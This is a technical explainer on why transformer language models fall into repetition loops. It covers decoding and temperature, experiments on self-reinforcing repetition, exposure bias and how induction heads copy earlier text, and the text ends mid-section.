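# Self-reinforcing repetition in transformers and its internal mechanisms

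## How a transformer writes text and what counts as a repetition loop

A language model is a program that continues text. It processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word, and produces one token at a time, using all the text so far as input. Most language models today are transformers, neural networks that pass text through a stack of layers. Sometimes a transformer's output enters a repetition loop, in which the same sequence of tokens repeats from some point on, often until the program reaches its length limit. *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Holtzman, Buys and colleagues, 2019) gave an early measurement of how often this happens. GPT-2 Large, an OpenAI model, ended 73.66% of its texts in a loop when it always chose the most likely token, while 0.28% of human texts met the same criterion.

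Xu, Liu and colleagues (2022) give a typical example in *Learning to Break the Loop*. They trained a transformer on Wikitext-103, a collection of more than 100 million words, and gave it a short passage about the rim of a crater to continue. The model wrote one sentence about the crater's age and its closeness to the Moon's south pole. It then wrote "The South Crater is located on the southern edge of the northern highlands" and kept repeating that sentence with no sign of stopping.

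The sentence's geography is doubtful, but its grammar is fine, and a reader who saw it once would probably read on. Its repetition is odd because the prompt contains no instruction to repeat, and the training text has almost no examples of such repetition. In Wikitext-103, a sentence directly follows its own copy in only 0.02% of cases. Imitation of repeated sentences in the training text can therefore hardly be the whole explanation.

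Newer models loop too. Lazaridis, Sharma and colleagues (2026), in *When Can One Neuron Fix Repetition Loops in LLMs?*, asked Google's Gemma 4 models for long factual lists at the default settings. The smallest model, E2B, looped in 7 of 8 attempts to list the 88 constellations. Chen and Wang (2026), in *When Do Repetition Loops Lock?*, found that loops were more common when prompts called for structured output than for prose, rising from 0% to 21% of answers in Qwen3-4B and from 7% to 16% in Llama-3.1-8B. *Don't Repeat Yourself* (2026) also lists loops in long chats, in small models run on people's own machines, and in quantized models, which store rounded weights to save memory.

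### From probabilities to tokens

At each step the transformer computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities by raising the number e to the power of each logit and dividing each result by the sum of all the results. The next step is to choose one token, which Jurafsky and Martin (2026) call decoding in *Speech and Language Processing*. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, so the same model with the same context always produces the same text. Sampling draws a token at random, in proportion to the probabilities.

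Temperature, written τ, adjusts the odds before the draw. The program divides every logit u by τ and then applies softmax:

p(token i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

For example, a model with a vocabulary of three tokens might produce these logits after "The South Crater is": 2 for "located", 1 for "named" and 0 for "visible".

| Temperature | "located" | "named" | "visible" | Entropy (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
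| 0.5 | 0.867 | 0.117 | 0.016 | 0.64 |
| 1 | 0.665 | 0.245 | 0.090 | 1.20 |
| 2 | 0.506 | 0.307 | 0.186 | 1.47 |

Greedy decoding picks "located" in every row because temperature never changes the ranking. As τ approaches zero, sampling becomes greedy decoding. The last column gives the entropy, −Σ p log₂ p, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. It is zero when one token has all the probability and peaks when the three tokens are equally likely, here at 1.58 bits. *Repetitions are not all alike* (Mahaut and Franzon, 2025) uses entropy to gauge a model's confidence and finds that entropy falls to low values as a loop continues.

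If the logit of "located" rises to 8 while the others stay the same, its probability at temperature 1 is 0.9988 and the entropy is about 0.015 bits. With entropy this low, a random draw would pick a different token roughly once in 800 tries. So randomness helps most before a loop has taken hold, and a low temperature removes much of that help. When Holtzman and colleagues sampled from GPT-2's 40 most likely tokens, 0.78% of texts ended in a loop. At a temperature of 0.7, the figure was 8.86%.

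The program appends each token it picks to the context and runs the model again. The model therefore predicts each token partly from its own earlier output, so generating a sentence can make the model more likely to generate it again.

### Inside the transformer

The network first converts each token into a vector, a long list of numbers. In *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) treat this vector as the start of a running total at that position, called the residual stream. Each layer reads the total and adds its own result. After the last layer, one matrix multiplication turns the total into logits. Because the components only add to the total, each token's logit is the sum of their contributions, provided a rescaling step is held fixed, as it usually is in such analyses. A researcher can therefore calculate how much any one component contributed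 directly to the logit for "located".

Two kinds of component do the adding. Attention heads move information between positions. A head computes three vectors from the residual stream at each position: a query q, a key k and a value v. At position i it compares the current query with the key of every position j up to and including i, and softmax turns the comparisons into weights:

aᵢⱼ = softmaxⱼ(qᵢ · kⱼ / √d), output at i = Σⱼ aᵢⱼ vⱼ

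Here d is the length of the key vectors, and a final matrix maps the output back into the residual stream. The better a position's key matches the current query, the more of its value the head copies to the current position. If three positions score 2, 1 and 0 after the division by √d, their weights are 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090, calculated as in the first example at temperature 1. The weights add up to one, so in this standard design a head must attend to something, even when no position holds anything useful. It cannot attend to later positions. Some heads, called induction heads, find an earlier occurrence of the current token and promote the token that followed it, so they are an obvious possible cause of any repetition.

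Feed-forward neurons work within a single position. In the simple form that Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe, a neuron multiplies the residual stream x by a fixed input vector, passes the result through a nonlinear function g, and adds a fixed output vector in proportion:

activation = g(x · w_in), contribution = activation × w_out

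The input vector acts as a pattern detector, and the output vector acts as the response. Even a small model like Gemma 4 E4B has 430,080 of these pairs.

### Telling a cause from a correlate

A neuron that becomes more active each time the South Crater sentence returns may be driving the loop, or it may respond to repetition without affecting what comes next. Observing the neuron cannot show which is true, so Lincroft, Chan and colleagues (2026), in *PatchLens*, distinguish methods that read a model's internal state from methods that change it and measure the effect on the output.

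Ablation is the crudest way to change a component's activity. The researcher switches the component off and looks at the output without it. This can be done by setting its activity to zero, replacing it with an average over many texts, or substituting its value from another text. If the probability of the next loop token drops, the component was contributing to that probability.

Activation patching is a narrower test that takes three runs. Lincroft and colleagues use one prompt about the Eiffel Tower, which the model completes with "Paris", and a nearly identical one about the Colosseum, which it completes with "Rome". In the third run, they feed in the Colosseum prompt again but replace the activity at one layer and position with its value from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer becomes "Paris", that activity was enough to produce the change in that context. To study loops, one would take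 a head's output from a context with ten copies of a sentence, insert it into a context with one copy, and check whether the model becomes more likely to repeat the sentence.

In steering, a researcher adds or subtracts a vector in the model's internal activity during generation and checks whether whole texts change. If adding the vector starts loops and subtracting it stops them, that is much better evidence that it helps cause loops than a correlation would be.

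Ferrando and colleagues describe two weaknesses of these tests. Zeroing a component can put the network in a state it never reaches on real text, so the damage may be poor evidence of the component's normal role. Other components may also compensate for the missing one (self-repair), so a component may matter even if removing it has no effect. Both problems apply to much of the evidence about repetition, so it seems wise to trust a finding more when several kinds of intervention support it.

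### An exact definition, and a looser measure

Mahaut and Franzon define a loop as follows. Write w_t for the token at step t. The text is in a loop with cycle length n if there is a step T such that

w_t = w_{t+n} for every t ≥ T

The text before T can be anything. If each word and punctuation mark in the South Crater output counts as one token, n is 14, for thirteen words and a full stop. T falls on the full stop just before the first copy, rather than on the copy's first word, because that full stop also recurs 14 tokens later.

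Real outputs are finite, so researchers replace "for every t" with practical criteria, which vary between papers. Holtzman and colleagues counted a phrase as a loop if it had at least two tokens and occurred at least three times at the end of the text. Mahaut and Franzon required a cycle of more than one token, repeated at least twice. Lazaridis and colleagues looked for an exact period of 5 to 40 tokens, repeated at least three times at the end. Loop rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

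The strict definition also misses some obvious loops. On the constellations prompt, Gemma 4 E2B got most of the first 47 entries right and then gave "Volans" for every entry from 48 to 88. The entry number changed on each line, so the tokens never repeated exactly. Lazaridis and colleagues call this a soft loop, as opposed to a tight one, and detect it by stripping the list markers and looking for four or more identical lines in a row.

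Many papers skip the question of where a loop begins and measure the overall amount of duplication. The usual score is rep-n, which Li, Lan and colleagues (2023), in *Repetition In Repetition Out*, give for a text of L tokens as

rep-n = 1 − (number of distinct n-token sequences) / (L − n + 1)

This n is the length of the sequences being compared, not the cycle length. The eight tokens "the rim is the rim is the rim" contain seven two-token sequences, of which three are distinct ("the rim", "rim is", "is the"), so rep-2 is 1 − 3/7, or 57%. They contain five four-token sequences, of which three are also distinct, so rep-4 is 40%. Two hundred tokens of the South Crater sentence repeated would have a rep-4 of 93%. In Xu and colleagues' experiments, rep-4 averaged 44.2% for greedy continuations and 1.1% for human text.

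Rep-n is easy to compute for any text, but it is a poor detector of loops. A long passage that starts looping only in its last few lines can score lower than a legal document full of stock phrases.

### Repetition that belongs in the text

People often repeat words for good reasons. Xu and colleagues mention names, set phrases and proverbs. Refrains and quotations also repeat words, and computer code depends on exact reuse. Li and colleagues reprint a Wikitext passage about generals' overcoats that repeats "rows of" and "buttons in groups of" to introduce new numbers each time. A GPT-2 model that continued the opening of this passage wrote that "the Army was not aware of the Army's role in the conflict", then repeated the statement without adding anything new.

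The formal definition does not capture this difference. A model that writes one word a hundred times at a user's request meets the definition of a loop, even though it is doing what the user asked. Useful repetition usually differs in that it ends, as when a song moves from the refrain to the next verse.

The overlap is a problem in practice because the standard remedy, a repetition penalty, lowers the score of any token that has already appeared, whatever the reason. Lazaridis and colleagues found that 22 of Gemma 4 E4B's 30 attempts at one programming task ran to the length limit with steadily worse syntax when the penalty was 1.30. The model replaced the Rust command "writeln!" with "writable!", which does not exist. A milder penalty of 1.15 left the code intact.

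### Starting, continuing and ending

What starts a loop, what sustains it and what ends it are separate questions, and the answers can involve different parts of the model. Lazaridis and colleagues ablated the layers of Gemma 4 E2B one by one and found that layers 13 to 15 had the strongest effect on the probability of the next loop token, but the edits that best prevented loops in complete texts were at layers 10 and 12. They interpret this to mean that the later layers commit the model to the next repeated token, while the earlier ones affect whether the text enters a loop at all. This result comes from one model and one kind of task, but it is a good reason to check which of the three questions any experiment addresses.

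Whether a loop ends depends heavily on the decoding method. Chen and Wang point out that once a text is in a loop, the chance that it stays there is the product of the chances of staying at each token. If every token of a 14-token sentence has a probability of 0.9988, pure sampling completes one more copy about 98% of the time, but fifty more copies only about 42% of the time. With greedy decoding, the loop cannot end as long as the loop token is even slightly more probable than every alternative at each position.

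Top-p sampling, a popular method that Holtzman and colleagues introduced to prevent degenerate text, can have the same effect. It draws from the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to a threshold, often 0.9. When the loop token alone reaches that threshold, it is the only candidate. Chen and Wang call such a position locked. In their tests on heavily repeated text, 71% to 100% of the repeated units stayed locked through the last ten repetitions under top-p sampling, and none did under pure sampling.

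Penalties can let the model escape a loop if they grow fast enough, but the need to protect useful repetition limits that growth. The DRY sampler, the subject of *Don't Repeat Yourself*, penalizes a token more heavily the longer the verbatim match it would extend. To spare formatting, it does not let a match run across a line break, colon, quotation mark or asterisk. This caps the penalty on loops made of short lines or fields. Chen and Wang found that 61% of locked loops stayed locked under DRY when the longest stretch without one of these characters was six tokens, compared with 0.2% when it was eight.

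## How each repetition raises the probability of the next

In self-reinforcement, the more often a sequence has occurred in the context, the more probable the model makes its next occurrence. A token in a loop can become almost certain this way, though it seldom starts out so. When Xu and colleagues tracked the word "located" through the South Crater loop, its probability rose with nearly every new copy of the sentence. Holtzman and colleagues had plotted the effect for a single phrase in 2019 and called it a positive feedback loop. They report that it held for the vast majority of phrases they tested, including randomly sampled ones.

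### The repeated-sentence experiment

To measure this, Xu and colleagues repeated a sentence 100 times, fed the whole text to a model and recorded the probability the model gave each token. The model had 750 million parameters in 16 layers and was trained on Wikitext-103. They used 1,000 sentences from each of three sources: Wikitext-103 articles outside the training set, the book collection BookCorpus, and strings of words drawn at random from the model's vocabulary.

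In their example, "I love oranges . I love oranges .", they compare the probability of "oranges" after "I love" with its probability after "I love oranges . I love". The word and the start of its sentence are the same in both cases, so the comparison isolates the effect of the earlier copy.

To do this for whole sentences, number the first appearance 0 and the later copies 1, 2, 3 and so on, so that copy n has n earlier copies in its context. Let p(n, l) be the probability of the l-th token in copy n, given everything before it, and let L be the number of tokens in the sentence. The three measures are the average token probability (TP), the rate of increased token probability (IP) and the winner rate (WR):

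TP(n) = (1/L) Σₗ p(n, l)

IP(n) = (1/L) Σₗ 1[p(n, l) > p(0, l)]

WR(n) = (1/L) Σₗ 1[p(n, l) > p(0, l) and the token is the model's top choice]

The expression 1[…] equals one if the condition holds and zero otherwise. Xu and colleagues then average each measure over the 1,000 sentences from a source. Here is how the measures work for the oranges sentence, with invented probabilities:

| | First appearance | Copy 1 | Copy 10 |
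|---|---|---|---|
| "I" | 0.020 | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| "love" | 0.050 | 0.45 | 0.97 |
| "oranges" | 0.001 | 0.40 | 0.98 |
| full stop | 0.300 | 0.25 | 0.95 |
| TP | 0.093 | 0.30 | 0.95 |
| IP | – | 75% | 100% |
| WR | – | 50% | 100% |

In copy 1, three of the four tokens have become more probable, so IP is 75%. If "love" and "oranges" are now the top choices at their positions, but another word is still more probable than "I", WR is 50%. By copy 10, every token is the top choice, so greedy decoding would repeat the sentence.

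TP is the average of the token probabilities. The probability that the model repeats the whole sentence is their product, which rises from 0.0045 in copy 1, where TP is 0.30, to 0.81 in copy 10.

In the real experiment, more than 90% of token probabilities rose after a single repetition, for sentences from every source. IP counts any rise, however small, so it measures how common the effect is, not how strong. All three measures kept rising with more repetitions, then levelled off. The pattern appeared for the word "general" in "She is named a proxy general under Gaara" and for "rounds" in a meaningless string that began "fría backed rounds".

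Real sentences, which had higher initial probabilities than the random strings, climbed faster and reached a higher ceiling. To check this within a single source, Xu and colleagues divided the Wikitext sentences into five equal groups by initial TP. The groups that started higher reached higher TP and WR, which they describe as stronger self-reinforcement. The proportional increase can still be far larger for random strings, where a word may go from almost zero to 0.5. But greedy decoding always picks the most probable token, so a token that starts with a high probability is more likely to be picked again. Since greedy decoding also tends to produce sentences with high initial probabilities, the sentences it writes are the most likely to be repeated.

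A good predictor should raise the probability of a sentence somewhat as it repeats, because after thirty copies it is reasonable to expect another. For *Humans and language models diverge when predicting repeating text*, Vaidya, Turek and Huth (2023) showed 100 online participants passages of 40 to 100 words from spoken stories. Each passage appeared two to four times in a row, one word at a time, and participants had to guess the next word at intervals. GPT-2 Small did the same task.

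People's predictions improved modestly with each presentation of the text, although the researchers had told them it would repeat. GPT-2 was almost perfect from the second presentation on. For one passage, the correlation between human and model accuracy across words was 0.87 on the first presentation, 0.24 on the second and 0.05 on the third. GPT-2 therefore needs unusually little evidence to predict a repeat. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (2025) attributes part of this gap between people and the model to language models' ability to recall exact words from many pages back, which people can't do.

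### Repeating only part of a sentence

The model in Xu's experiment was small even for 2022. In *Understanding In-Context Learning from Repetitions*, Yan, Xu and colleagues (2023) ran the test on Meta's OPT models (125 million to 30 billion parameters) and LLaMA models (7 to 65 billion). Every model assigned the repeated sentences a much higher probability after ten copies than at first. When the team repeated "Answer is A", LLaMA-7B's probability for "A" after "Answer is" rose from 0.03 to almost 1.

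The earlier finding that unlikely sentences level off at a lower probability did not hold in the larger models, where even strings of random tokens rose from a probability near zero to close to one. Yan and colleagues suggest that the difference comes from model size and the amount of training text. The newer models had trained on trillions of tokens, and the older one on about a hundred million words. If that is right, the lower ceiling is a limitation of small models. A likely sentence presumably still has a higher probability during the first few copies, which is when a loop forms.

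The team then asked how much of a sentence has to recur. They kept some tokens fixed and filled the other positions with new random tokens in each copy. For example, if "Apple", "is" and "red" were fixed, the context might be "Apple there is red", "Apple logo is red", "Apple juice is red". The main experiments used random strings of five to ten tokens and repeated the pattern 20 times.

A single shared token was enough to produce reinforcement. With two shared tokens, the probability rose from about 0 to 0.4 within several repetitions when they were adjacent, but only to about 0.2 when other tokens separated them, and the size of the gap made little difference. Each additional shared token strengthened the effect, as did a larger model, especially for separated tokens. Yan and colleagues call this token co-occurrence reinforcement, in which any two tokens that keep appearing together become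 linked, so that the first raises the probability of the second. They see the reinforcement of whole sentences as the combined effect of many such links.

This result probably helps to explain soft loops such as the "Volans" list, since partial matches between lines are enough for reinforcement.

To find out which information the effect depends on, Yan and colleagues repeated the adjacent-token experiment on LLaMA-65B but blocked each position from attending to the one just before it. Reinforcement fell by a factor of ten. It therefore seems to require not only a way to look up similar tokens but also a record of what preceded each token, which induction heads use too.

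The team attributes this tendency to patterns in ordinary text. They counted words in 5.7 billion tokens of Wikipedia and found that the more often a word has already appeared in a passage, the more likely it is to appear again. They also trained three small models to continue passages, and the one without access to the words shared between the opening and its continuation ended with the highest loss. Learning that words recur should therefore help a model predict text. Whole sentences almost never repeat back to back in Wikipedia, so the team assumes that the model generalizes from repeated words to repeated sentences.

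The same tendency is useful when a prompt contains worked examples, because the model learns from the repeated format what form its answer should take, but it can also mislead the model. On a multiple-choice test, Yan and colleagues gave LLaMA-65B five solved questions and rearranged the options so that the correct answer was always D. Compared with ordinary examples, this raised its accuracy on new questions whose answer was D from 60% to 77% and lowered its accuracy on all the others from 64% to 58%. The repeated link between "Answer:" and "D" had the same kind of effect as a loop, although nothing in the test looks like one. Self-reinforcement is therefore hard to treat as simply a defect, because a model without it might also be worse at learning from its prompt.

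### Reinforcement in a model's own output

In all of these tests the researchers supplied the repeated text. Zhu, Hao and Wang (2023), in *Penalty Decoding*, instead took their measurements while GPT2-XL, the largest GPT-2 model, was writing its own continuations of web pages. Whenever a sequence of n tokens recurred, they compared its average token probability with that of its previous occurrence. For a generated text of L tokens, their score is

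SRₙ = (number of recurrences more probable than the previous occurrence) / (L − n + 1)

The scores, in percent, were:

| Decoding method | SR₁ | SR₂ | SR₃ | SR₄ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 44.12 | 43.16 | 39.80 | 37.82 |
| Sampling from the 5 likeliest tokens | 23.71 | 10.83 | 6.88 | 4.81 |
| Top-p sampling, threshold 0.95 | 17.62 | 5.01 | 2.92 | 1.71 |

In text generated by greedy decoding, more than a third of all four-token sequences were repeats that were more probable than their previous occurrence. This confirms that the effect occurs in natural output, at least in one model.

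The score does not quite support the conclusion Zhu and colleagues draw from the lower rows, that random sampling suppresses self-reinforcement. It divides by all sequences in the text, not just those that recur, so it falls whenever a text contains fewer repeats, even if every repeat is more probable than the last. Sampling may lower the score only by producing fewer repeats. The single-token column is also hard to interpret, because a common word such as "the" will often be more probable the second time for reasons unrelated to repetition.

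A better test is to add repetition to a model's output and see what happens next. *Why Full-Duplex Speech Models Collapse in Long Conversations* (Kim, Godiva and colleagues, 2026) did this with two full-duplex models, Moshi and PersonaPlex, which listen and speak at the same time and produce text tokens along with their audio. They keep only about the last four minutes of a conversation in memory, so they can run indefinitely. In 40 replayed conversations of up to an hour, repetition set in during 90% of PersonaPlex's runs and 65% of Moshi's. One conversation was stuck on "you go back to your normal life" after six minutes.

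For each model, the team chose 20 conversations that later became repetitive and went back to a point at least 30 seconds before the repetition began. They then forced the model to output the word "purple" between 0 and 32 times, let it run freely for 20 seconds, and counted how often it used the word. Neither model had used "purple" in the previous two minutes, and neither used it without insertions. In PersonaPlex, the share of all words that were "purple" rose sharply over the first four insertions and reached 28.4% at 32. In Moshi, the share also grew but stayed below 10%.

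The models were sampling at random here, so the effect does not depend on greedy decoding. It also does not require a sentence, or any reason in the conversation to talk about purple. The strength of reinforcement differed greatly between the two models, so we can't assume it is constant across models. Because Kim and colleagues selected conversations that were already heading for repetition, the numbers may be higher than they would be in conversations that were not.

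They also looked at PersonaPlex's unprompted loops. In each run, they traced the word that dominated the repetitive stretch back through the earlier output. Its share of the output had started to rise before the loop met their criterion for repetition, which suggests that the loop grew gradually from a word already in use rather than starting suddenly.

In their tests of ways to prevent loops, 35% of Moshi's runs stayed free of repetition without any change. A penalty on recently used words raised this to 100%. That is consistent with recent words feeding the loop, but a strong enough penalty would reduce repetition whatever its cause. Keeping the first entry in the model's memory, which normally drops out after four minutes, raised the share from 35% to 90% without directly adjusting word probabilities. Self-reinforcement may therefore keep these loops going, while something else connected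 with the lost entry makes most of them possible.

### Repeated input that makes a word less likely

*When More Becomes Less* (Wang, 2026) found a case in which, unlike those above, more copies of a word do not mean a higher probability. The experiment repeats one word up to 30 times, then measures the probability that the same word comes next, either directly after the copies (adjacent) or after some intervening text (displaced). With "river" as the word, the adjacent prompt would be "river river river", and the displaced prompt would be "river river river. The word I keep thinking about is".

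In the adjacent position, the probability rose and levelled off by about 20 copies, much as in Xu's curves. In the displaced position, it rose at first and then fell. For Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, the average peaked at 0.125 with five copies and fell to 0.062 with thirty. For Qwen2.5-14B, the average fell from 0.223 with three copies to 0.065.

In Wang's tests, the average probability curve turned downward before 30 copies of a word in 12 of 13 models, and was still rising at 30 copies in the other, SmolLM2-1.7B. In a follow-up with Spanish, Chinese, German and French, the average curve turned downward before 30 copies in 30 of 42 combinations of model, language and wording. Wang also reports a reliable drop in all 13 models and all 42 combinations, but this is weaker evidence because of how the drop is calculated. It is the difference between a word's highest probability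 and its probability at 30 copies, divided by the highest. Since the highest is taken over a range that includes 30 copies, the drop can never be negative, and any noise in a flat curve would make it positive.

Even after the fall, the repeated word remained much more probable than it would have been without repetition. In four models, its probability was between 0.042 and 0.260 after the full block of 30 copies. When Wang replaced the block with random words, with 30 copies of "table" or with nothing, the probability dropped below 0.001. So the extra copies undo only part of the earlier gain.

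This fits the definition used by Xu and colleagues, who counted a token as repeated only if the same words had preceded it in an earlier copy. After "river river", another "river" continues an established pattern. After "The word I keep thinking about is", the model has no earlier example of what follows, since the previous copies of "river" are only examples of "river" following "river". Repetition seems to strengthen the tendency to continue a sequence, at least up to a ceiling, rather than make its words more likely in every context. This suggests that a few words of a new clause could help considerably in ending a loop. However, Wang tested only single words in written prompts and ran the adjacent test on just three models, so extending this to loops of whole sentences is a guess.

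A model can attend heavily to repeated text and still become less likely to repeat it. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the share of attention from the displaced position to the repeated block rose from about 0.11 with three copies to 0.47 with thirty, while the probability of the repeated word fell.

### High probability and exposure bias

Two older explanations of loops are easy to confuse with self-reinforcement. One is that loops are just what very probable text looks like. Holtzman and colleagues compared human writing with the output of beam search, which keeps several candidate continuations and looks for the most probable one overall. Word probabilities in the human text rose and fell constantly, while those in the beam-search text stayed high as it repeated itself.

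Self-reinforcement is a rise in a token's probability as the text repeats, which is different from the probability being high to begin with. "America" is close to certain after "the United States of" even the first time the phrase appears. The word "rounds" in Xu's random string started near zero and rose as the string repeated. IP measures only the rise, because it compares each token's probability with that of the same token in the first copy. In a greedy loop, the model first writes a sentence because its probability is high, and reinforcement then makes that sentence the top choice again.

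Exposure bias is the other possible explanation. A language model is trained to predict the next token of text that people wrote, but in use it continues text that it wrote itself. If its own text contains small errors, the argument goes, the model is working from unfamiliar input, so it makes more errors and moves further from the kind of text it was trained on. This drift could end in a loop.

In *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, He, Zhang and colleagues (2019) tested whether errors accumulate as a model generates text. They gave a transformer either human text or its own earlier output and compared the quality of what it wrote next. If errors accumulate, human text should lead to much better continuations, and the advantage should grow as the preceding text gets longer. They found almost no advantage. On one standard quality score, the ratio between the two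 conditions stayed between 0.998 and 1.003 as the preceding text grew from 20 to 60 words. The model even recovered well from human text with its words shuffled, as normal human text led to continuations that were only 6% to 10% better.

*Why Exposure Bias Matters* (2022) disputes this conclusion. It defines exposure bias in terms of imitation learning, in which a system learns by copying an expert. It reports that errors do accumulate under that definition, and that perplexity, the usual measure of how well a model predicts text, does not reflect them.

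Xu and colleagues' simpler objection to the recovery result is that He and colleagues sampled from the full distribution. A random draw soon changes the wording, so the new sentence no longer matches the old one and copying stops. Greedy decoding has no random draws to interrupt the copying. On this view, the experiment is sound but provides little evidence about loops, which seems right given how rarely GPT-2 loops under sampling.

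Exposure bias cannot be the same thing as self-reinforcement, however the dispute over it ends. Xu's repeated sentences came from Wikipedia and books, not from the model, and their probabilities still rose. Exposure bias also predicts only that the text will get worse, which could mean nonsense as easily as repetition. It may still contribute indirectly, because ordinary training text rarely contains anything like a hundred identical sentences in a row, so a model has little chance to learn that it should stop.

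### From artificial repeats to spontaneous loops

Xu and colleagues wrote the copies themselves because models do not always loop, and when they do, the copies often differ by a word or contain a stray end-of-line marker, which makes it impossible to compare them token by token. They also wanted to know whether the effect applies to any sentence or only to sentences that a model would write. The drawback is that their model is given the second copy. In a spontaneous loop, the model first has to start the old sentence again instead of a new one.

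The averages don't show whether the model will begin the sentence again. The first word is probably the hardest to repeat, because no earlier words in the sentence match the previous copy. In the invented example above, half the tokens of copy 1 are winners, but "I" is not among them, so greedy decoding would begin a different sentence and the loop would never start. A high TP or WR shows that a sentence would be easy to complete once begun, which is more relevant to how a loop continues than to how it starts. It is therefore useful to compare loops that arise from ordinary prompts with loops induced by a repetitive prompt, as Mahaut and Franzon do.

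In the same paper, Xu and colleagues tested more directly whether the artificial test matters for real output. They fine-tuned their model on artificially repeated sentences, with a target that halved each token's probability from one copy to the next, a method they call DITTO. Afterwards, TP, IP and WR fell as copies accumulated, and duplicate sentences in the model's own greedy text dropped from 14.5% to 2.85%. Training against artificial repeats thus reduced spontaneous ones, which suggests that the two are related.

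The connection between self-reinforcement and repetition in generated text looks looser when DITTO is compared with Straight to Gradient (SG), a training method that raises the probability of tokens that have not yet appeared in the context. SG left self-reinforcement in place, and the three measures still climbed with each copy, while DITTO reacted to artificial repeats in the opposite way. Yet the two models repeated phrases about equally often, with a rep-4 of 23.0% for SG and 22.0% for DITTO, about half of the original 44.2%. They differed more in whole sentences, where SG had 5.24% duplicates and DITTO had 2.85%. These continuations were only 100 tokens long, which leaves little room for a sentence to repeat as many times as it does in the artificial test.

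## Induction heads and the copying of earlier text

Yan and colleagues' blocking experiment suggested that self-reinforcement depends on a record of what preceded each token. Induction heads rely on the same record, so they are the leading candidates for the parts of a transformer that keep a loop going.

Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022) defined induction heads in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, and later work on loops relies on their definition. They were studying in-context learning rather than loops. In-context learning is a model's use of patterns or examples in its prompt without any change to its weights, and they proposed that induction heads account for most of it.

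### How two heads copy a token

Suppose a text contains token A followed by token B, and later A appears again. In the South Crater loop, A could be "South" and B "Crater". Two heads in different layers turn the second "South" into a prediction of "Crater":

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from every position to the position before it and copies across the identity of the token there. The position of "Crater" now carries the information that "South" came before it.
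2. In a later layer, the induction head at the second "South" forms a query that matches any position whose preceding token was "South". The key at "Crater" fits, so the head attends to "Crater" and not to the first "South".
3. The induction head copies the identity of "Crater" into the residual stream at the second "South", in a form that raises the logit of "Crater".

*On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) explains that the circuit needs two layers because the position of B and the second A have nothing in common at first. A previous-token head has to copy A's identity to B's position before a later head can search for it. Olsson and colleagues tested this by changing the architecture so that each key was a blend of the keys at its own position and the one before, which made a previous-token head unnecessary. One-layer models, which otherwise never formed induction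 heads, then learned to make good use of earlier text.

In GPT-2, they also saw signs of a different mechanism that produces the same result. In this mechanism, the earlier head attends from the second A to the first and copies its position. The later head uses that position to attend to the next token, B.

Their definition of an induction head ignores the route and looks only at behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that appears twice. The head must attend to the tokens that followed earlier occurrences of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). Random tokens make this a clean test, since knowledge of language is no help in predicting them. For a sequence of s random tokens and its repeat, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, calculate a head's prefix-matching score as

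score = (1/(s − 1)) Σᵢ a(s + i, i + 1), for i from 1 to s − 1

where a(p, q) is the attention from position p to position q. If s is 4, the fifth position holds the first token again, and a perfect head attends from there to position 2. The score shows only where a head attends. A head can score highly and still lower the logit of the token it finds, and some heads do exactly that.

Induction heads can also match text loosely. In a model with 13 billion parameters, Olsson and colleagues found heads that copied random tokens exactly but also attended from a German sentence to the corresponding words of its English version. *The Dual-Route Model of Induction* (2025) suggests that copying tokens and copying meanings depend partly on different heads. In Llama-2-7B, switching off the heads that copy tokens did not affect the model's ability to produce synonyms, which seems to depend on heads that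 copy meanings. Soft loops, in which the lines differ slightly, might therefore involve more than exact copying.

### Why more copies strengthen the prediction

One earlier "Crater" is enough for the circuit to work. More copies can strengthen the prediction because of the way softmax divides attention. Suppose every position that matches the query gets a score of s and every other position gets 0. If m positions match and u do not, the share of attention that goes to the matches is

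share = m·eˢ / (m·eˢ + u)

All the matching positions hold the same token, so their contributions add up to a single push towards B. Take s = 5, and let 1,000 tokens of ordinary text come before the South Crater loop. Each copy of the 14-token sentence then adds one matching position and 13 others:

| Earlier copies | Attention on "Crater" |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.13 |
| 5 | 0.41 |
| 10 | 0.57 |
| 50 | 0.82 |

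The share climbs quickly and then levels off below 0.92, because each new copy also adds 13 positions that do not match. If full attention raised the logit of "Crater" by 8, one copy would raise it by 1.0 and ten copies by 4.5. "Crater" would then be about 34 times as likely, relative to any other token, after ten copies as after one. The numbers are invented, but the curve has the same shape as the ones Xu and colleagues measured in their repeated-sentence experiment. If a head already gave nearly all its attention to a single match, more copies would raise the logit very little.

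Earlier text can contain different continuations of the same word. Olsson and colleagues give an example from the opening of *Harry Potter*, where "Mrs" comes before "Dursley" twice and then before "Potter". Their model became worse at predicting that "Potter" as induction heads formed during training. Similarly, at the end of a sentence, an induction head finds the first word of every earlier sentence. A sentence that has occurred once supplies only one of those words, but after ten copies it supplies ten. This may partly explain why the first repeat is the least likely.

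Within the South Crater sentence itself, "the" comes before both "southern" and "northern". A head that matched only "the" would split its attention between them, while a match on "on the" or "of the" would identify a single continuation. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) reports that heads favour longer matches. A position that followed a two-token match drew more than twice the attention of one that followed a single-token match, and positions after three-token matches drew still more. This fits Yan and colleagues' finding that each additional shared token strengthens reinforcement.

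However, matching text does not always trigger copying. *France or Spain or Germany or France* (2026) examined the induction heads of Llama-2-7B in sentences that name the same country twice in a list of alternatives. The heads attended strongly to the earlier mention when the context made the repetition sensible, but not in control sentences.

### Copying depends on many heads

The argument that induction heads cause loops has three premises: they promote tokens that already appear in the text, they come to dominate the output during a loop, and weakening them ends the loop.

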